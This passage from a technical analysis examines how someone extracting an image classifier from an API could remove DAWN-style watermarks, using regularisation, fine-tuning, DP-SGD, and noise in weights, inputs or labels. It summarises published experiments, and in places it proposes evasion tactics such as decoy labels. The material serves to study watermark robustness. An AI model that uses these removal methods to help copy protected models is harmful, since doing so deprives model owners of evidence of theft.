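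The table shows watermark accuracy followed by test accuracy at the end of training, which lasted 500 epochs for the first four rows and 250 for the others. The networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs are ResNet34 in the first and last columns of results and DenseNet121 in the two dropout columns, because ResNet34 has no dropout layers.

| Task and network | No regularisation | Dropout 0.3 | Dropout 0.5 | Weight decay |
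|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, MNIST-3L | 14% / 11% | 12% / 11% | 13% / 11% | 97% / 96% |
| Digits, MNIST-5L | 98% / 97% | 12% / 11% | 11% / 13% | 98% / 93% |
| Traffic signs, GTSRB-5L | 97% / 88% | 98% / 88% | 98% / 89% | 25% / 79% |
| Ten objects, CIFAR10-9L | 73% / 76% | 25% / 70% | 25% / 75% | 25% / 47% |
| Traffic signs, pretrained | 84% / 97% | 95% / 86% | 98% / 93% | 73% / 77% |
| Ten objects, pretrained | 98% / 89% | 97% / 86% | 98% / 87% | 97% / 81% |
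| 256 objects, pretrained | 94% / 73% | 32% / 57% | 21% / 49% | 76% / 68% |

Regularisation worked best for the copier on CIFAR10-9L, where a dropout rate of 0.5 cut watermark accuracy from 73% to 25% and test accuracy by only one point. An ownership test that requires 50% watermark accuracy would miss this copy, although 25% may still prove copying if unrelated models rarely match the watermark.

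On the same ten kinds of object, the pretrained networks kept 97 or 98% of the watermark under every setting. They were also more accurate, and a copier can choose the network as well as the regularisation. At the end of training, a pretrained copy had 89% test accuracy and an almost complete watermark, while a small copy had 75% accuracy and a quarter of the watermark. A copier who chose the small copy to remove most of the watermark would therefore lose 14 points of accuracy. For traffic signs, the only setting that brought the watermark below 50% left the copy nine points less accurate than the same network unregularised, and 18 points less accurate than the pretrained one.

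Dropout also weakened the watermark in the 256-object task, but the copies reached only 57% and 49% test accuracy, compared with 73% for the unregularised ResNet34. This task has fewer than 100 training images per class, so dropout may have kept the copies from learning unusual but correct examples as well as the false ones. We can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from dropout, because the paper doesn't include a DenseNet121 trained without it.

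### Runs that failed to train

Szyller and colleagues attribute the MNIST-3L result to the network's capacity. They argue that reducing capacity can keep the watermark out but also makes the copy useless. The weight-decay result contradicts this explanation, because the same network reached 96% test accuracy and 97% watermark accuracy with weight decay, which doesn't add capacity. Without watermarks, it had reached 98.6% test accuracy in ten epochs. The unregularised run therefore looks like failed training, since its 11% test accuracy is about what a network would score by answering "1" to every digit.

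The MNIST-5L runs with dropout are also suspicious because test accuracy jumped between about 10% and 50% during training while the training loss stayed low. A low loss means the network was classifying most of the 60,000 training digits correctly, and such a network would normally recognise new digits too. A fault in the training or the measurement is a likelier explanation than a conflict between dropout and 250 false labels.

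Other figures suggest unstable training. MNIST-5L needed 100 epochs to become accurate with the marks and ten without them. CIFAR10-9L peaked at 79% with the marks and 84.6% without, a large drop when only one label in 200 was false. For GTSRB-5L with weight decay, the paper gives a best test accuracy of 71% and a final one of 79%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, since the final accuracy can't exceed the best.

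That last network used λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, a very weak penalty, which apparently cut the watermark from 97% to 25%. The same λ had no effect on the watermark in MNIST-5L. The optimiser may be part of the reason. Szyller and colleagues trained all but one of their models with Adam, which scales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. If the penalty is scaled in the same way, it can produce large steps once the network has fitted the data and the other gradients are close to zero. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, so it doesn't show whether the GTSRB-5L result would recur in repeated runs.

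These problems weaken the evidence about capacity without helping the copier. In the one MNIST-3L run that trained properly, a network with 62,346 parameters learned the digits and kept almost the whole watermark.

Szyller and colleagues' explanation for the pretrained networks is also doubtful. They suggest that ResNet34, with about 21 million parameters, has so much spare capacity that regularisation can't keep the watermark out. But DenseNet121 has only about eight million parameters in its standard form, not many more than the six million of CIFAR10-9L. With a dropout rate of 0.5, DenseNet121 kept 98% of the watermark on the ten-object task, while CIFAR10-9L kept 25%. The number of parameters can hardly explain such a difference. Pretraining might explain it, or the larger images (224 pixels across instead of 32), which contain more detail to memorise. The networks may also differ in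 where they apply dropout.

### Choosing the settings without correct labels

Szyller and colleagues add that a real copier would struggle to find good settings. Tuning λ or choosing the best epoch requires test images with correct labels, and copiers usually need all their data for training. But the copier could set aside some of the API's answers and use them as test labels. In the digit example from the deployment calculation, 99.57% of those answers are unaltered.

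Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, studied this kind of substitute. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong and the errors spread evenly over c classes, a network's error on the noisy labels is

noisy error = true error × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η

With ten classes and η = 0.00426, a copy with a true error of 25% would have a measured error of 25.3%, and one with 23% would have 23.3%, so the gap between them would still be almost two points. DAWN doesn't spread its false labels evenly, but altering 0.43% of the answers can't change measured accuracy by more than 0.43 points, however the API chooses them.

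Chance variation in the held-out sample is a larger source of error. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that, with probability 1 − δ, accuracy on n held-out examples overstates accuracy on the whole noisy distribution by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is 4.8 percentage points. If a copier held out a tenth of the queries, it would be 3 points with 25,600 queries and 1.5 points with 100,000.

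The held-out answers also have to come from suitable images. In KnockOff, these answers measure how well the copy imitates the victim on ImageNet photographs, which may differ from the images customers will send. A copier who uses PRADA has few real images to hold out. The objection about labelled data is therefore reasonable for copiers who lack relevant images, but it doesn't apply to the regularisation experiment, where the copier had the entire training set and could easily have held some back.

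However, accurate tuning won't necessarily remove the watermark. The next table gives watermark accuracy, then test accuracy, both at the epoch with the best test accuracy. A copier with perfect test data would choose that epoch.

| Task and network | No regularisation | Dropout 0.3 | Dropout 0.5 | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, MNIST-3L | 14% / 11% | 12% / 11% | 13% / 11% | 98% / 96% |
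| Digits, MNIST-5L | 98% / 97% | 11% / 51% | 9% / 53% | 99% / 94% |
| Traffic signs, GTSRB-5L | 95% / 89% | 98% / 90% | 98% / 90% | 17% / 71% |
| Ten objects, CIFAR10-9L | 92% / 79% | 35% / 75% | 25% / 77% | 32% / 72% |
| Traffic signs, pretrained | 70% / 98% | 98% / 89% | 98% / 93% | 87% / 92% |
| Ten objects, pretrained | 99% / 90% | 98% / 88% | 97% / 88% | 100% / 89% |
| 256 objects, pretrained | 93% / 73% | 36% / 59% | 22% / 49% | 69% / 68% |

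A copier who picked the most accurate setting in each row would keep at least 70% of the watermark on every network. For CIFAR10-9L, that setting is no regularisation, which gives 79% test accuracy and keeps 92% of the watermark. To remove the watermark, the copier has to choose a less accurate copy. A copier willing to give up two percentage points of accuracy in each row would succeed only with CIFAR10-9L.

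Such a copier also needs to know when the regularisation is strong enough. Held-out answers can't show that, but decoys might. The copier could give false labels to 250 randomly chosen images from its own training set and check how many of those labels the finished surrogate reproduces. DAWN's marks are also isolated false labels on ordinary images, so the surrogate should reproduce both at similar rates. The estimate would be rough because DAWN often swaps in a class to which the victim model already gives a fairly high probability, and that class may be easier to learn than a random one. This check would need neither the trigger set nor correct labels, but Szyller and colleagues do not test a copier who uses it.

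### Early stopping in larger networks

In the DAWN runs without regularisation, excluding the failed MNIST-3L run, the copies already had 70 to 99% of the watermark at their most accurate epoch, so stopping there would have left most of it in place. Early stopping should help the copier more if networks memorise false labels only late in training, as the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes.

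Recent work suggests that this is common in larger networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 small photographs, 1,400 of which showed cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small and shallow networks became worse at recognising cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger and deeper networks reached their best accuracy only after they had memorised every car, and further training did them little harm.

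Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also put the random labels on cats and dogs, which is closer to what DAWN does. Except at the smallest size, the deeper networks again memorised all the false labels before reaching their best accuracy, although the accuracy of some then fell visibly. In another set of runs, they regularised training by randomly cropping and flipping the images, and all five types of network still memorised every random label. These networks had about 2.7 million parameters, fewer than CIFAR10-9L, so the effect doesn't require a very large model.

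They also worked out when early stopping helps a simpler learner, which compares inputs through a fixed similarity function. One part of this function picks up the shared rule, and another gives the learner room to store exceptions. Let b be the strength of the second part relative to the first, and ε the share of random labels. Early stopping helps only if b is below

b_c = (1 − a²)/a², where a² = (2/π)(1 − ε)²

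The threshold is 1.45 when 20% of labels are random and about 0.6 when fewer than 1% are. When false labels are as rare as DAWN's, more of these learners do best if they train to the end, by which point they have memorised the exceptions. The theory doesn't explain how a deep network would reach a suitable balance between the two parts.

None of these runs used weight decay, and the runs with cropping and flipping used no dropout or label smoothing either. A copier could combine all of these with early stopping and might get a different result. In preliminary tests, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) found that a dropout rate of 0.2 before the last layer made no significant difference to how much correct information remained in ResNet-18's inner layers while it memorised false labels. This is a different measure from how many false labels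 the network memorised. Both papers study image classifiers, so they don't show how regularisation affects false labels in large language models.

### Regularising a finished copy

The copier can also let the surrogate memorise the watermark and attack it afterwards. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack of this kind for someone who has a watermarked network's parameters. The attacker collects new images from the same domain and labels them with the watermarked network, then trains the network on some of them with weight decay until the watermark is gone. This also lowers test accuracy, so the attacker then fine-tunes the network (trains it further in small steps) on the remaining images.

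The attack works because the new images don't contain the triggers. During ordinary training, each marked example pushes up the parameters that store its label. Without the marked examples, weight decay multiplies a parameter used only for the watermark by 1 − ηλ at every step. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1, the parameter would halve in about 6,900 steps. Weight decay also shrinks the parameters used for the main task, but training on the new images pushes them back up.

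Shafieinejad and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of watermark that the owner trains into the network: the word "TEST" printed on images, a fixed pattern of noise, and a set of 100 abstract images. They gave half of the training images to the owner and half to the attacker. The table compares the time needed to train the original network with the time needed for the attack. When they trained a new network on the watermarked one's answers, its accuracy was up to 0.3 points below the original's on MNIST and up to 3.7 points below on CIFAR-10. The short attack matched that accuracy, and the long attack recovered more.

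| Dataset and watermark | Original training | Short attack | Long attack | Accuracy lost after long attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, printed word | 3.5 min | 0.59 min | 3.3 min | 0.1 points |
| MNIST, noise | 2.6 min | 0.77 min | 3 min | 0.1 points |
| MNIST, abstract images | 2.6 min | 2.1 min | 3.8 min | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, printed word | 166 min | 20 min | 150 min | 1 point |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 178 min | 20 min | 123 min | 0.4 points |
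| CIFAR-10, abstract images | 112 min | 33 min | 190 min | 0.9 points |

The attack reduced watermark accuracy from close to 100% to at most about 11% on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10. This meets the paper's definition of full removal, which allows for chance matches.

A copier who has extracted a model from a DAWN-protected API owns the surrogate and can use this attack, most safely by training on new images labelled by the surrogate itself. The surrogate gives its ordinary answers to images outside the trigger set. The copier therefore needs a second collection of relevant images, but no correct labels or further API queries. Reusing the original API answers would bring back the marked responses, which the surrogate could learn again. Sending new images to the API would avoid the old marks but add new ones at the same rate.

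The published results probably overstate how easily a copier could remove a watermark with regularisation. Shafieinejad and colleagues decided when to end the regularisation phase by monitoring watermark accuracy, which an attacker can't measure without the trigger set. They also trained a separate classifier to recognise watermarked networks, and suggest using it to decide when to stop. It made no mistakes on small test sets of MNIST networks, but one version needed 294 marked and unmarked networks to train on, and they tested it only on the printed-word and noise-pattern watermarks. For DAWN, decoys would be an easier guide, since the copier could plant them before training the surrogate and check when it no longer reproduces them.

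The watermarks also differ from DAWN's. The printed word and the noise pattern appeared on a tenth of the training images, always with the same label, so the network could learn each as a pattern shared by many images. DAWN's marks share no such pattern, and each depends on a single photograph, which may make them easier to erase because fewer examples established each one. The abstract images are more like DAWN's marks because the network had to learn a fixed set of them, but they look nothing like its other inputs.

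Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, object that the attack assumes as much relevant data as the owner used for training, and that anyone with so much data could train a new model from scratch. This is only partly true if the images are unlabelled, because labelling can be the expensive part and the watermarked network does it for free. Their own method brought watermark accuracy below 20% with a fifth of the training data, and reduced test accuracy by an average of 0.3 points on MNIST and 1.7 on CIFAR-10. But it teaches the network to ignore patches that cover part of an image, so it may not work against DAWN, whose marked photographs have no such patch. How hard it is to get the data needed against DAWN probably depends on the task. Someone copying a bird classifier can download another 50,000 photographs, while someone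 copying a classifier of medical scans may have used every available image in the first extraction.

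## Adding noise to gradients, weights, inputs or labels

A copier can also try to reduce memorisation by adding random noise, which disrupts patterns that depend on a single example more than those shared by thousands. The copier can add noise to the gradients that adjust the network during training, the weights (the network's parameters), the images or the labels. Gradient noise has the clearest theory and the strongest experimental results, though nearly all those results come from watermarks that the owner trained into the network.

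### Noise in the gradients

An example's gradient gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would raise the network's loss on that example fastest. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and steps the opposite way. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) first shortens any gradient that is too long, then adds noise to the total. For a batch of B examples with gradients g₁ to g_B, each step is

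w ← w − (η/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + z]

Here w is the weights, η is the step size, ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of a gradient, and C is the maximum length allowed. The vector z contains one random number for each weight, redrawn at each step from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.

Late in training, the marked heron photograph, falsely labelled "kingfisher", has a gradient about a thousand times as long as that of each correctly labelled photograph. If the lengths are 20 and 0.02 and C is 1, clipping shortens the marked gradient to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. This slows memorisation by a factor of 20 but doesn't stop it, because the shortened gradient still points the same way and training uses the photograph again on every pass.

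The noise limits the effect of these repeated visits. With 50,000 photographs, batches of 500 and 100 passes, training takes 10,000 steps, and the marked photograph is used in about 100 of them. Its total push towards "kingfisher" is at most 100C. The noise from all 10,000 steps adds up to a random push along the same direction, with a standard deviation of 100σC. If σ is 2, the noise is typically twice as large as the marked photograph's maximum push. A pattern shared by 5,000 photographs can contribute up to 5,000 times as much as one photograph, so the network still learns it. The calculation assumes that the marked photograph's gradient always points in the same direction, which is only roughly true.

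*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of attacks that tamper with training data, gives a similar explanation for why DP-SGD works against them. Tampered examples tend to produce longer gradients that point in unusual directions. DP-SGD limits the length of these gradients by clipping them and obscures their direction by adding noise. An API watermark resembles such an attack because its owner plants false examples in someone else's training data.

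Like other regularisation, DP-SGD suppresses rare but correct examples along with the watermarks. It also adds noise to the gradient for every weight. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000σC at each step, or 2,000C in the example, while the whole batch can contribute at most 500C. Much of the noise cancels over many steps, but it still makes training slower and less accurate, especially for large networks.

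### A limit on watermark accuracy

DP-SGD comes with a guarantee called differential privacy, whose original purpose was to protect people whose records are in a dataset. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) gives the usual definition. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₀ and D₁ that differ in at most one example, and any set O of possible finished models,

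Pr[A(D₀) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[A(D₁) ∈ O] + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one example hardly changes which models training is likely to produce. The term δ, often around 10⁻⁵, allows for rare exceptions. Anyone who knows C, σ, the batch size and the number of steps can calculate values of ε and δ that a DP-SGD run satisfies.

To apply this to a watermark, let D₀ be all the answers the copier collected and D₁ the same answers without the marked heron. Let O contain every model that labels this heron "kingfisher". The definition then limits how much more often the copy gives the false answer because the mark was in its training data. Averaging over all the marks gives

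expected watermark accuracy ≤ exp(ε) · q + δ

where q is the average rate at which a copy gives an altered answer when that one marked response is missing from its training data. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, in *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, measure how strongly a network has memorised a label by the difference between these two rates, with and without the example. Differential privacy therefore limits the average memorisation of a mark to (exp(ε) − 1) · q + δ.

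The rate q differs slightly from the chance match rate because the copy has still trained on all the other marks. For DAWN, the two rates should be close. Szyller and colleagues looked at the last hidden layer of their marked networks and found the marked images scattered among the ordinary ones. They concluded that a network learns each mark as an individual exception. If so, training on the other marks would do little to help the copy match the missing one.

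The table shows the limit for several values of q, ignoring δ. The first two values are the highest match rates that Liu and colleagues measured for DAWN on CIFAR-10 and on ten ImageNet classes, and the last is the rate assumed in DAWN's formula for ten classes.

| Match rate without the mark (q) | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 3% | 8.2% | 60% |
| 5% | 14% | Over 100% |
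| 10% | 27% | Over 100% |

A limit above 100% rules nothing out. This happens once ε exceeds ln(1/q), which is 4.6 for a match rate of 1%, 3.5 for 3% and 2.3 for 10%. Applying the definition to the opposite event, that the copy does not match, gives a second limit of 1 − exp(−ε)(1 − q − δ). This limit is always below 100%, but at ε = 3 it is about 95%, too high to help a copier.

Noise can also loosen the limit by making the copy less accurate. By the estimate used earlier, a ten-class model with 90% test accuracy matches about 1.1% of altered answers by chance, and one with 38% accuracy matches about 6.9%. At ε = 3, the limit is 22% for the more accurate model, but it exceeds 100% for the less accurate one and so rules nothing out.

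Even a low limit doesn't guarantee removal. Suppose unrelated models match 1% of the marks, and a copier trains at ε = 3 on data containing 109 marks. The copy may keep up to 20% of them on average, or about 22. The probability that an unrelated model would match that many is about 2.6 × 10⁻²², so an owner who set a suitable threshold in advance could still prove copying. At ε = 1, the limit is about three marks, and roughly one unrelated model in ten would match as many. A copier who wants to rely on the guarantee alone therefore needs an ε close to 1, which takes much more noise.

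The limit applies to the average over many training runs, so a single run could come out higher. At ε = 3 and a match rate of 1%, the limit on the average alone allows up to a 40% chance that the copy keeps at least half the marks. At ε = 1, this falls to about 5%. The definition also covers groups of k examples, but ε becomes kε and δ grows too. For all 109 marks at once, the limit on the probability is far above 1 even at ε = 1, so it gives no information about the trigger set as a whole.

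Groups also matter if DAWN marks similar photographs together, as its designers intended for a real deployment. When three near-identical herons are all labelled "kingfisher", removing one leaves two with the same wrong label. The copier therefore has to count all three as a group, which raises the factor at ε = 1 from 2.7 to 20. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) similarly proves that the guaranteed protection against attackers who alter k training examples shrinks by a factor of exp(−kε). A copier could avoid the problem by keeping only one photograph from each group of near-duplicates.

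A copier could use less noise than the theory requires, because they only need the marks to disappear and don't have to prove that ε is small, as someone protecting medical records would. They could check the result with decoy labels of their own.

### DP-SGD against watermarks trained in by the owner

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, tested DP-SGD on watermarked networks to find out whether an owner can make a model both private and watermarked. Each trigger set held 100 images unlike the rest of the training data: clothing for the MNIST digit classifier, digits for the Fashion-MNIST clothing classifier, and traffic signs for the CIFAR-10 object classifier. They set the privacy budget ε to 3 and the clipping norm C to 1, and repeated each combination ten times.

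| Dataset | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, DP-SGD | Watermark accuracy, ordinary training | Watermark accuracy, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 97% | 36% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 86% | 99% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 38% | 97% | 12% |

On the two easier datasets, DP-SGD removed about two-thirds of the watermark and lowered test accuracy by one or two points. That drop is relative to other watermarked networks, because every network in the table carries a watermark. On Fashion-MNIST, a network with neither watermark nor DP-SGD reached 91%, five points higher than the watermarked network trained with DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, DP-SGD reduced the watermark to about what chance would produce, but the network's accuracy was only 38%, which leaves it with little commercial value.

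The one-third match rate that remains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST would fail a test that requires 50%, but it may still be evidence of copying. If unrelated models match a tenth of the trigger labels, the chance that one matches at least 36 out of 100 is about 3 × 10⁻¹², and the chance that it matches at least 30 is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Matching 36 is strong enough evidence even after a search through a million trigger sets. Matching 30 is weak support for an accusation after such a search, which would produce about 0.02 false matches, but it is strong enough against one client whom the owner had named in advance.

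Szyller and Asokan tried DP-SGD with three values of ε, and watermark accuracy stayed below 50% at all of them, though larger trigger sets survived somewhat better than small ones. When they applied DP-SGD only to the main data and trained on the trigger set in the ordinary way, watermark accuracy returned to 97% on MNIST and 99% on Fashion-MNIST, and rose to 67% on CIFAR-10. The networks were therefore able to learn most of the trigger set, and the clipping and noise had prevented it. An owner who trains the model can exempt the trigger set in this way, but one who relies on an API watermark can't, because the copier runs the training and treats every API response alike.

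These results are indirect evidence about API watermarks, because the triggers were unlike anything else in the training data. DAWN's marked images do have similar, correctly labelled images in the training data, which should make the marks harder to learn under DP-SGD, though DAWN tends to assign plausible wrong classes, which may partly offset this. The privacy limit applies to both kinds of mark because it holds for any training example. But neither Szyller and colleagues nor Lukas and colleagues tried DP-SGD on a copy trained from an API's marked answers, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

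How much accuracy DP-SGD sacrifices is just as uncertain. Szyller and Asokan chose a small network for CIFAR-10, ResNet20, because it could hold all the ownership marks they were comparing, and they point out that other private methods are more accurate. One of these, ScatterDP, trains a small classifier on features computed by a fixed formula, but they argue that the classifier is too small to store a watermark. Another common approach trains the network on public data first and uses DP-SGD only for the last stage. They left this out because many industries, such as healthcare and finance, have no suitable public data. However, a copier who uses KnockOff already starts from a network trained on public photographs, so the fall in accuracy to 38% may greatly overstate what such a copier would lose by using DP-SGD.

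DP-SGD is much less effective when many marks push the network the same way. Szyller and Asokan also tested radioactive data, a method for recognising models trained on a particular set of images. The owner slightly alters some of the images (10% in this test) so that their features shift in a chosen direction, and leaves the labels correct. A model trained on these images has a lower loss on the altered versions than on the originals, and the owner tests for this difference. DP-SGD reduced the average difference from 0.284 to 0.091 on MNIST, from 0.191 to 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.202 to 0.19 on CIFAR-10. All three remained well above the 0.01 that the test required. DP-SGD's privacy limit applies to single examples, so it doesn't stop the model from learning a shift that thousands of images share. An API owner can't use radioactive data as it stands, since the client supplies the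 images.

### Noise in the weights

Adding random noise to a copy's weights after training should damage isolated exceptions first, for much the same reason that dropout does. Measurements are needed to determine how much noise a copy can tolerate before its ordinary answers get worse, and the published tests don't establish this for DAWN.

Lukas and colleagues tested an attack called weight shifting, which moves each of a network's filters away from their average, adds random noise on CIFAR-10, and then trains the network a little further to repair the damage. They designed it to attack watermarks written directly into the weights. Their results table lists DAWN as surviving it, but they write that the DAWN copy they used for attacks of this kind had already lost its watermark during extraction. These statements can't both be true of the same copy, so the result isn't evidence for or against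 DAWN.

Noise in the weights can also strengthen a watermark if the owner controls the training. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) trained networks to give the trigger answers even after random noise had changed their weights. This let them prove that changing the weights by less than a certain amount would not remove the watermark.

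The proof concerns a smoothed version of watermark accuracy. The judge makes many copies of the suspected network, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to the weights of each, and takes the median of their watermark accuracies. If an attacker changes the weights by a total distance r (the square root of the summed squared changes), the distribution of noisy copies shifts by r. Because the shifted distribution overlaps the original one, the median after the attack can't fall below the Φ(−r/s) quantile of the original copies' accuracies, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

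For example, with s = 1 and r = 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.16. The owner sorts 10,000 noisy copies by watermark accuracy and takes the value 16% of the way up, with a small allowance for sampling error. For a CIFAR-10 network with printed words as triggers, this value was 51%, so any attack that moves the weights by less than 1 leaves a median watermark accuracy of at least 51%. The guaranteed median was 93% for a distance of 0.8 and 5% for 1.2. Adding more noise during training, by raising s to 1.2, increased the guaranteed median at distance 1 to 98% but reduced test accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2%. A network trained without this method reached a test accuracy of 89.3%.

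The certified distances are short compared with how far ordinary training moves the weights. One epoch of fine-tuning at a low learning rate moved them by between 2 and 3, and a rate ten times higher moved them by almost 20. Bansal and colleagues argue that the certificate should be judged against the most damaging change possible. They could reduce a network's test accuracy to 8.4% by moving its weights 1.8 in the worst direction, so no certificate could usefully extend beyond that distance.

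In practice, the watermark often survived beyond what its certificate guaranteed. After 50 epochs of further training on labels produced by the watermarked network itself, a CIFAR-10 copy kept 81% of the trigger answers, compared with 30% when the watermark was trained without noise. When the attacker added strong regularisation, these figures fell to 27% and 8%. But when the attacker had correct labels, the watermark trained with noise did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than the one trained without it, keeping about 10% of the trigger answers compared with 14 to 17%. These figures come from querying the copy normally. The smoothed test, which requires access to the weights, gave 100% in the attacks without regularisation and 0% in the one with it.

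An API owner can't use this certificate. It covers networks made by editing the owner's weights. A surrogate made by extraction starts from other weights, often random ones, and may have a different architecture, so there is no meaningful distance between the two networks. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their watermark doesn't resist an attacker who trains a new network from scratch on the marked network's answers. For the smoothed test, the copier would also have to hand over the surrogate's weights. And the owner would have to add the noise during the copier's training, with 100 random draws at each of 20 noise levels for every batch of triggers.

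Bansal and colleagues' method suggests a risk for a copier who adds weight noise throughout training. If the noise is too weak to prevent memorisation, the network may learn the marks in a form that withstands later changes to its weights. Bansal and colleagues added noise to the weights only when training on the trigger images, so their experiments don't show whether using it for every example would prevent memorisation or make the marks harder to remove.

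### Noise in the training images

A copier can add fresh random noise to each image on every pass through the data, so the network has to give the same label to many slightly different versions of it. This discourages the network from relying on fine detail, but a marked photograph may remain easy to recognise. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If noise changes each value by about 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, it moves the image a distance of about 2.8. If two heron photographs typically differ by 0.25 per value, they are about 14 apart. The noisy versions of a marked heron photograph are then much closer to the original than to other heron photographs, so the network can learn the false label for all of them.

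Szyller and colleagues didn't test noisy training images against DAWN. The closest results are for random cropping and flipping, which also vary the images on every pass. These didn't prevent memorisation in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments. Lukas and colleagues tested DAWN itself by training new networks on the API's answers with standard augmentation of this kind and 1 or 2% of responses marked. The watermark survived on CIFAR-10, where the copy exceeded their threshold of 16.41%, but the ImageNet copy lost it while staying within five points of the victim's test accuracy.

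The ImageNet result is bad for the owner because the copier did nothing special to remove the mark. It is unclear how much augmentation contributed. With 1.28 million training images, a network trained in the usual way often doesn't fit all its training labels, and isolated false labels would be among the last it learned. The KnockOff copies that kept most of DAWN's marks had trained for 200 epochs on only 100,000 images, so they had much more opportunity to memorise.

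Adversarial training is usually used to make a network harder to fool. Instead of adding random noise, the copier searches within a small distance of each training image for the version that most increases the network's loss, then trains on that version with the original label. Szyller and Asokan expected this to act as a strong regulariser and interfere with watermarks, but the watermarks survived almost completely.

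| Dataset | Watermark accuracy with adversarial training | Test accuracy without and with it | Accuracy on adversarial images without and with a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 99% / 97% | 95% / 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99% | 87% / 80% | 69% / 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 82% / 78% | 82% / 65% |

A plausible reason is that adversarial training keeps each image's label, so the network has to give the false answer for the marked image and for everything close to it. This enlarges the exception instead of weakening it. In these experiments, the watermark harmed adversarial training more than adversarial training harmed the watermark, as the last column shows. Szyller and Asokan suggest that the random trigger labels make it easier to find changes that fool the network.

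The triggers were again images unlike the training data, but there is also evidence on DAWN. Lukas and colleagues tested adversarial training from scratch, among other attacks, and report that only one attack removed DAWN on CIFAR-10. The successful attack instead averaged the API's answers over several versions of each image. Adversarial training therefore left more than 16.41% of the watermark, but they don't give the exact figure, which could be well below the 50% that DAWN's deployment example requires.

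Radioactive data, by contrast, failed its test after adversarial training, which reduced the difference in loss to 0.003 or less on all three datasets, below the 0.01 needed. Its mark consists of tiny changes to the images, and adversarial training overwrites them by making similar changes to every image. DAWN changes only the labels, which adversarial training preserves.

### Noise in the queries sent to the copy

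The copier can add noise to each query that the finished copy receives, instead of during training. If the copy has memorised a false label for a small region around the marked heron, the noise may move the query outside that region, where the copy answers "heron". The copier can strengthen the effect by running the copy on, say, 20 noisy versions of every query and returning the most common answer, which takes 20 times as much computation. The noise will also cause errors on ordinary images unless the copy was trained with similar noise, but that training could enlarge the falsely labelled region around each marked image.

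Lukas and colleagues tested this kind of noise, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.2, along with blurring and compression. These input changes often weakened the watermarks they studied without removing them. Their DAWN test used the same extracted copy as the weight-shifting test, and they report that this copy had already lost its watermark. Szyller and colleagues report results for trigger queries to which the judge adds noise. At a noise level of 0.25, all six copies still gave more than half of the altered answers, and at 0.5 only one did. They don't report how accurate the copies were on ordinary images with the same noise, which a copier would need to know before adding noise to every query.

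### Noise in the labels

Randomly changing labels is a poor way to remove a watermark, because it affects genuine answers as often as marked ones. If the copier relabels a random share of the images, the same share of the marks disappears. To bring a fully memorised watermark below 50%, the copier would have to change more than half of all the labels. In the digit example, that means changing about 12,800 answers to remove 55 marks. Discarding half of the answers would remove as many marks and do less harm, because the copy would learn nothing false from the missing ones.

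The copier could instead draw the random labels afresh on every pass. Suppose that each time an image comes up, it keeps its label with probability 1 − r and otherwise receives one of the m classes at random. On average, the loss is then

(1 − r)(−ln p_y) + (r/m) Σ (−ln p_c)

where p_y is the probability the network gives to the original label and the sum runs over all m classes. This is exactly the loss for label smoothing with α = r, so the mark should survive for the same reason: the false label is still the best answer.

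Label noise might work better when combined with early stopping. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's theory, early stopping helps a wider range of learners when more of the labels are random. If a copier randomised a fifth of the labels, the network might reach its best accuracy before it memorised the marks. The noise would also lower the best accuracy the copy can reach. Neither the DAWN experiments nor those of Lukas and colleagues include this combination.

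Label noise is more promising when the copier adds it to votes. In PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), the copier would split the API's answers into, for example, ten parts and train a separate network on each. The ten networks then vote on the labels of new images, the copier adds a little noise to the vote counts, and the final copy trains only on the winning labels. Each marked response reaches just one network, so it can change at most one vote per image. However, the copier needs a second collection of images, and each network learns from only a tenth of the answers, which could make the labels less accurate than the API's own. Szyller and Asokan mention PATE but didn't test it, for the same reason they left out training on public data.

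*Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes averaging the API's answers over varied versions of an image as a way around altered outputs. This also produces new labels, but it works by recovering the genuine answer rather than hiding the false one in noise.

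## Finding the altered responses before training

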